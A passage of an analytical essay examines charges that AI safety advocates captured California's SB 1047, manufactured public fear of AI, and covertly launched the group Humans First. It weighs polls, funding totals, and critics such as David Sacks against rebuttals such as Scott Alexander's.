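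Calvin says that Wiener led the work on SB 1047. In a May 2024 interview quoted by Pirate Wires, he said that Wiener had published a statement of intent in mid-2023 and then asked the Action Fund and the other sponsors to help develop it. According to Calvin, the sponsors gave technical advice, and Wiener and his staff "made the final call". He also said that inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener, were part of the reason for creating the Action Fund.

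These accounts conflict less than they seem to, since a senator can originate a bill and have the final say while outsiders supply most of the language. Even Alexander, a supporter, wrote that the bill owed much of its detail to its three sponsors, though he credits the public computing cluster to Economic Security California Action's side of the coalition, not to CAIS. The committee then removed an exemption, narrowed the shutdown duty and rewrote key definitions, and Anthropic obtained further changes in August. "In all but name" may be a reasonable description of how the technical core began, but it is a poor description of the text that reached Newsom.

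The July version of SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division to review companies' compliance reports, charge fees and, from 2027, adjust the computing threshold that determined which models the law covered. It was reasonable to worry that safety advocates might take over this division. The August amendments removed it and gave some of its functions to the existing Government Operations Agency.

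The final bill kept the Board of Frontier Models, although the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, said that it had been removed too. The board would have had nine members and approved the agency's regulations and guidance, including its rules for auditors. One seat was for an expert in AI safety, which the five-member board proposed in June did not include. Someone from Hendrycks's circle could plausibly have filled that seat, but the governor would have made the appointment and the Senate would have had to confirm it. Members could have no financial interest in anything the board regulated, and the other seats included one for industry and one for the open-source community. Safety advocates could therefore have influenced the board but would have been far from controlling it.

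Ball was milder on the podcast than in print. He called the bill "very much improved" and worried less about a takeover than about incompetence. He said the Government Operations Agency mostly provides internal services such as personnel and computing, and might produce guidelines that companies could satisfy by ticking boxes. He also thought the state could abuse its power to write rules for auditors. For example, if the rules required an auditor to see how customers used a model, the developer of a freely downloadable model could not pass because it would have nothing to show.

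Regulation can become box-ticking even when everyone acts in good faith, and safety advocates may have neglected such risks. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, wrote in a comment on the forum post *AI regulation is unsafe* that supporters of regulation had not thought much about how regulatory capture could make an AI catastrophe more likely.

A year later, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argued that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. SB 53 moved in that direction by using a revenue threshold. Such a rule puts its direct costs on the incumbents.

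### Sacks, Anthropic and Alexander's rebuttal

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the capture charge against a different target, Anthropic. He accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. A few weeks earlier, Newsom had signed SB 53, which Anthropic supported. Its revenue threshold makes SB 53 a weak example of a law that hurts startups.

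Sacks had stronger evidence for the regulatory capture charge in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported in July that the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Both sell access to closed models and would benefit if rivals found it harder to release open ones. Anthropic answered that it had "never advocated for a ban" on open-weight models, according to the software developer Simon Willison. In the same response, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. In this case the safety argument and the commercial interest favor the same policies, which was mostly not true of SB 1047.

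By September the suspicion had spread across the political spectrum. In the New Republic article *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) favored regulation but warned against leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI. *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, blamed fear of superintelligence for concentrating the industry. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) countered that industry insiders and political groups were amplifying many of the online attacks on people who warn about AI. If so, the attackers have their own interests, but their criticism could still be correct.

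Alexander (2026) offered the fullest rebuttal that October, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He argues first that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Second, he argues that company leaders held these views before they had companies to protect. Amodei, for example, was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. Third, he argues that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb".

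The 2013 debate is strong evidence that Amodei means what he says. Alexander's comparison of insiders and outsiders is weaker, because he gives no matching survey of company employees and one of his two leading examples of an unaffiliated expert, Geoffrey Hinton, worked at Google until 2023. Alexander also points out that Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. If a financial stake is a reason to discount LeCun's view, it is also some reason to examine Amodei's.

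A larger gap is that Alexander defends people's sincerity, but regulatory capture can happen even when people are sincere. Amodei could have feared superintelligence since 2013 and still prefer the safety rules that suit Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, grants that the insiders believe their warnings but argues that this gives no one else a reason to believe them.

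Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, takes the objection further. Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and had praised the August amendments to SB 1047, was answering another essay by Alexander, who wanted to keep open a plan in which the more responsible AI companies race ahead, use their lead to work on safety and release their systems as late as they can. Buterin thinks this is in practice the same as an openly domineering race for AI supremacy. Power would end up with a few companies without anyone plotting it, because well-meaning people trusted them with it.

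## The "doomer" label and the charge of a manufactured movement

People use "doomer" both to describe someone who thinks AI may well cause a catastrophe and to dismiss that person as an alarmist. People who make the astroturf charge also claim that ordinary people would worry much less about AI if wealthy donors had not paid to frighten them.

### Hendrycks's estimates

People in AI often state the risk as p(doom), their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that nobody has a scientific way to calculate it. People also mean different things by "doom". Some mean extinction, while others would also count the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control.

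In 2023 Hendrycks put his p(doom) above 80 percent and said it had been about 20 percent two years earlier, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of quotations that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That September he told TIME that he expected an international AI arms race unless countries coordinated closely, and that he thought such a race would have an 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that could kill all or most of humanity.

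The two estimates aren't quite consistent. If the risk is 80 percent with an arms race, the overall risk can exceed 80 percent only if the risk without one is even higher, which is surely not what Hendrycks meant. Either the numbers are rough or his p(doom) also includes outcomes that most people survive. Still, in 2023 he clearly thought doom was much more likely than not.

His estimate was well above those of most famous people who share his concern. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction and that Elon Musk has put it as high as 20 percent. Dario Amodei sees a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly".

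The "doomer" label fits Hendrycks, at least as of 2023, but it is a poor way to identify a fringe. If estimating the risk at 10 percent is enough to make someone a doomer, the word also covers Hinton, Musk and more than half of the AI researchers in the 2024 survey that Alexander cites. In the same survey, 72 percent said AI safety research deserved higher priority.

Calling Hendrycks a doomer also doesn't show that he is wrong. His estimate matters when weighing his advice, because a person who expects catastrophe should accept sacrifices that someone with a p(doom) of 1 percent would refuse. But the Action Fund's proposals don't depend on an estimate of 80 percent. SB 1047 covered harms starting at $500 million in damage, and a legislator could want to stop chip smuggling without expecting a catastrophe.

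### From technology blogs to the Pentagon

Technology writers were using the word "doomer" before federal officials took it up. In 2024, *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, on the technology blog Techdirt, accused the movement of marketing itself as help for the global poor and then turning to "AI Doomerism". A Politico headline from the same year brought a similar word, "doomsayers", to political readers.

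In November 2025, a month after he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, David Sacks wrote on X about a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks argued effective-altruist billionaires had manufactured the public's distrust of AI with "propaganda money". His evidence was a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States.

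That gap is large enough to need explaining, but it is weak evidence that donors caused it. China and the United States differ in many other ways, including how freely people can criticize a technology their government promotes. To support his claim, Sacks would need to show that American opinion moved after the money arrived, or that people who saw the funded material became more worried than people who didn't.

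The industry was also paying for persuasion. The super PAC Leading the Future had raised over $140 million in contributions and commitments, according to *The Influence Machine*, an article that draws on reporting by WIRED. Its affiliate Build American AI funded posts by lifestyle influencers with left-of-center audiences, who didn't disclose the payments. These posts are a clearer example of paid messages presented as ordinary opinion than a think tank with a named donor is.

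The attacks intensified sharply in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had posted about the risk of extinction, and some people dismissed the post as fear marketing ahead of the company's stock market listing. Altman and Amodei then also issued loud warnings, and Trump rejected the idea of an international slowdown. On September 14 the Free Press published an essay by Shyam Sankar, an executive at the defense software company Palantir. *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026) called effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and compared its "doomsayers" to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard.

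Around the same time, the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Its under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, called the movement's ideology "dangerous", and Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to strong-arm the military. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) described the campaign as a way for opponents of regulation to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. The movement is a convenient target for a Republican administration, since 70 percent of members surveyed in 2024 leaned left.

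By this point the attack reached far beyond people with a high p(doom). *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a National Public Radio guide, describes a range of competing factions rather than two sides. Steve Bannon, for example, wants strict controls on AI and is not an effective altruist. Yet the theory of a single plan remained popular. In late October, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), a Stanford Review investigation, alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown through PACs, charities and research groups.

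### What the billion-dollar totals count

Sacks took his $1 billion figure from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has spent years mapping organizations concerned with existential risk from AI. She counts money that a small group of donors gave to study or reduce that risk. Dustin Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy is "by far" the largest, and the others include Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. Her map has hundreds of entries, including university laboratories and blogs. She calls the movement "top down". Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that it was "more fragmented and less sinister" than that.

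Weiss-Blatt's total seems about right for the whole field, but it isn't a lobbying budget, and it doesn't separate policy work from other spending. According to AlgorithmWatch, which monitors the social effects of automated systems, Open Philanthropy alone directed $336 million to research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. If Weiss-Blatt's total includes that money, as it presumably does, up to a third of it paid for alignment research.

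Moskovitz's money makes up most of the larger total too. *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the "America First" advocacy group Bull Moose Project, says that effective-altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic have already spent $5.9 billion. About two thirds of that, $3.9 billion, is grants from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and AI accounts for a minority of its giving. The remaining $37.8 billion in the headline figure is pledges, including one by Anthropic's seven founders to give away 80 percent of their equity.

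Bull Moose also counts more than $611 million in political giving, 99.8 percent of it to Democrats. Moskovitz gave $135 million of that, and the other large donors include Bankman-Fried, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. The total covers politics in general, and the report's summary has no figure for donations connected with AI. Rich Democrats have many reasons to give to Democrats, so while Republicans can learn something useful from the total about the politics of people who fund AI safety, they can learn very little about how much anyone spent to regulate AI.

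CAIS is a small part of either total. Open Philanthropy had given it more than $10.5 million by early 2024, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* puts the amount at over $12 million. The higher figure is about 1 percent of Weiss-Blatt's total and 0.2 percent of Bull Moose's, although Bull Moose names CAIS first in its list of "front groups, captive think tanks, and fiscal sponsors". Neither total shows who paid for the Action Fund.

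### Humans First

The best evidence for a manufactured movement is Humans First, a group that campaigns against the big AI companies. The co-founders of CAIS, Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, were involved with Humans First before it existed.

Joe Allen, a writer and editor on Bannon's War Room program, was looking for a way to organize conservatives against AI. He opposes transhumanism, the belief that technology can help people move beyond human limits, and told Transformer that he had never expected AI to bring collective ruin. He thought the "doomers" exaggerated, but believed their warnings could be the basis for a social movement. Allen met Zhang and Hendrycks in 2025 and says they began discussing Humans First that summer. In January 2026, Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, another CAIS employee, incorporated the organization in California.

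CAIS staff also helped find its leaders. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said they had asked him and others to suggest someone to run the conservative half. He recommended Amy Kremer, a Tea Party organizer who had helped arrange the rally before the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol but took no part in the attack. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organizer, led the left half.

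Humans First launched in March 2026 and called itself a grassroots organization. At a town hall in New York that month, a reporter from Spitfire News asked about money, and an organizer said CAIS had incubated the group. Jeremy Ornstein, a strategist for Humans First, confirmed this in NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* and added that CAIS had made an initial loan, which the group would repay from donations.

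Humans First acknowledged the connection within weeks of its launch, at least to reporters who asked. Kremer told Transformer in the summer that the group had not yet repaid the loan, but would not say how large it was. The group didn't answer when Transformer asked whether it had other funders. Transformer also has an interest here because Coefficient Giving is its main funder, as it disclosed in the article.

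Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier, made the fullest version of the astroturf allegation. He wrote that Zhang and Agarwal had not advertised their jobs at CAIS when they incorporated Humans First, that they set up a companion organization to lobby two months later, and that the group's website did not name its founders. He concluded that the effective-altruist left had built Humans First as a "censorship vehicle" to win over conservatives. Sacks shared Schachtel's allegations on X and called the group a "censorship power play".

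Schachtel has a point about the launch. CAIS employees incorporated Humans First and CAIS money started it, so it was not simply a grassroots group, and its founders should have disclosed this on the website. The censorship claim is much weaker. Humans First campaigned for a Florida bill that would require parents' permission before children could use companion chatbots. In May it asked Trump to order safety tests for the most powerful models before release, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. Neither proposal is a plan to suppress political opinions, though Spitfire News reasonably worried that age checks would increase surveillance of adults.

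Schachtel also concedes that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, who both signed a declaration on AI that other safety advocates had organized, may have come to their views honestly. "The coalition's architects didn't build these views," he writes. "They harvested them." This hurts his larger argument, because if he is right, the funders paid to organize opinions that people already held.

The criticism seems to have changed the group. In April, a month after the New York meeting, Humans First became a purely conservative organization chaired by Kremer and began moving its left wing into a separate group. Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the joint arrangement "just wasn't going to work" because the two sides operate so differently. In Transformer's assessment, the attacks from people Trump listens to also played a significant role. Allen,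 who wanted to keep the group nonpartisan, left.

Kremer also told the Examiner that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz, that he had not donated to CAIS for several years, and that Humans First was independent of CAIS by the time she joined. Transformer's account makes the last claim doubtful, because CAIS staff were still asking for names when Steinhauser recommended her. No record shows that Moskovitz funded Humans First directly. But CAIS made the loan, and Open Philanthropy had been one of CAIS's biggest donors, so his grants may have helped indirectly. None of this reporting describes a role for the Action Fund.

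The rebrand didn't satisfy conservative critics. The Daily Wire cited NBC's reporting on the organizers' left-wing backgrounds as proof that the populism was only branding. Nathan Leamer, who co-leads Leading the Future's advocacy arm, made the opposite complaint, comparing Kremer to a leader of the storming of the Bastille. A Republican consultant claimed, apparently wrongly, that Humans First had posted a photo of AI-generated protesters.

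Transformer reported from a July demonstration against a data center in Kenilworth, New Jersey, where more than 30 people turned out in wildfire smoke and heavy rain. Local residents had already been objecting to the project at council meetings, so CAIS's money did not create their anger about it. They included Democrats, Republicans and people unhappy with both parties, and those who spoke to the reporter knew little about Humans First beyond its name. Renee Spaziani, a local organizer, learned only that day that Kremer had helped organize the January 6 rally.

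### Does public concern need a sponsor?

Opinion polls support the same conclusion. In a 2025 Pew survey, 51 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Kremer prefers to cite a poll from the AI Policy Institute in which 77 percent of Republicans wanted regulatory guardrails. That poll deserves more caution because the institute campaigns on the issue and its founder once worked in the effective altruism movement.

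If donors had manufactured these fears, the public should share the donors' own worries. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing professionals who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among worries about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. This is fairly strong evidence against Sacks's charge, because a group trying to spread concern about extinction had no reason to invent that result. Adelstein likewise told Roytburg that most people's fears "are not the ones the billionaires talk about".

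By September, 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to a Politico poll that Forlini cites. This is compatible with the earlier poll, since a person can think extinction is possible and still worry more about a job. But the later poll makes it harder to say that the safety groups' message never reached the public. The heads of AI companies must be partly responsible for the public's concern, since their warnings that month got far more attention than anything from CAIS.

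Open Philanthropy responded to Sacks in a statement to Roytburg, saying that AI has great potential as well as "unprecedented risks" and that leaders across the political spectrum share its concern. That is true, but it doesn't address how much the group's grants have spread that concern.

### Hendrycks and effective altruism

Hendrycks told the Boston Globe in 2023 that 80,000 Hours, a career-advice group in the effective altruism movement, had steered him toward AI safety, but he denied being an advocate for the movement. In March 2026, when critics suggested that the movement had used CAIS to plant Humans First among conservatives, CAIS wrote on X that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better", NBC News reported. CAIS had by then accepted millions of dollars from the movement's largest grantmaker, so critics had reason to ask when it had adopted that view.

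Hendrycks has since put his objections in writing. In *Suicidal Compassion*, published in September 2026, he argues that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. Utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, has strongly influenced effective altruism. One effective altruist recommended the essay in a forum post titled *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, calling it well informed and saying that the movement had to be ready to answer it. The essay makes it hard to see Hendrycks as a loyal agent of the movement, even if the movement's money helped build his organization.

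The essay appeared in AI Frontiers, a site for expert commentary that CAIS launched in 2025. On November 19, 2026, the site published a more direct attack, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, in which Williams (2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that "humanists" should take the lead instead. Williams speaks for himself, not for CAIS. The site publishes a wide range of views, including an article against early bans on legal personhood for AI and a philosopher's guide to AI welfare.

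Sacks and Williams both distrust effective altruists. Sacks thinks they are holding back the American AI industry, while Williams thinks they are too closely tied to the industry to stop it.
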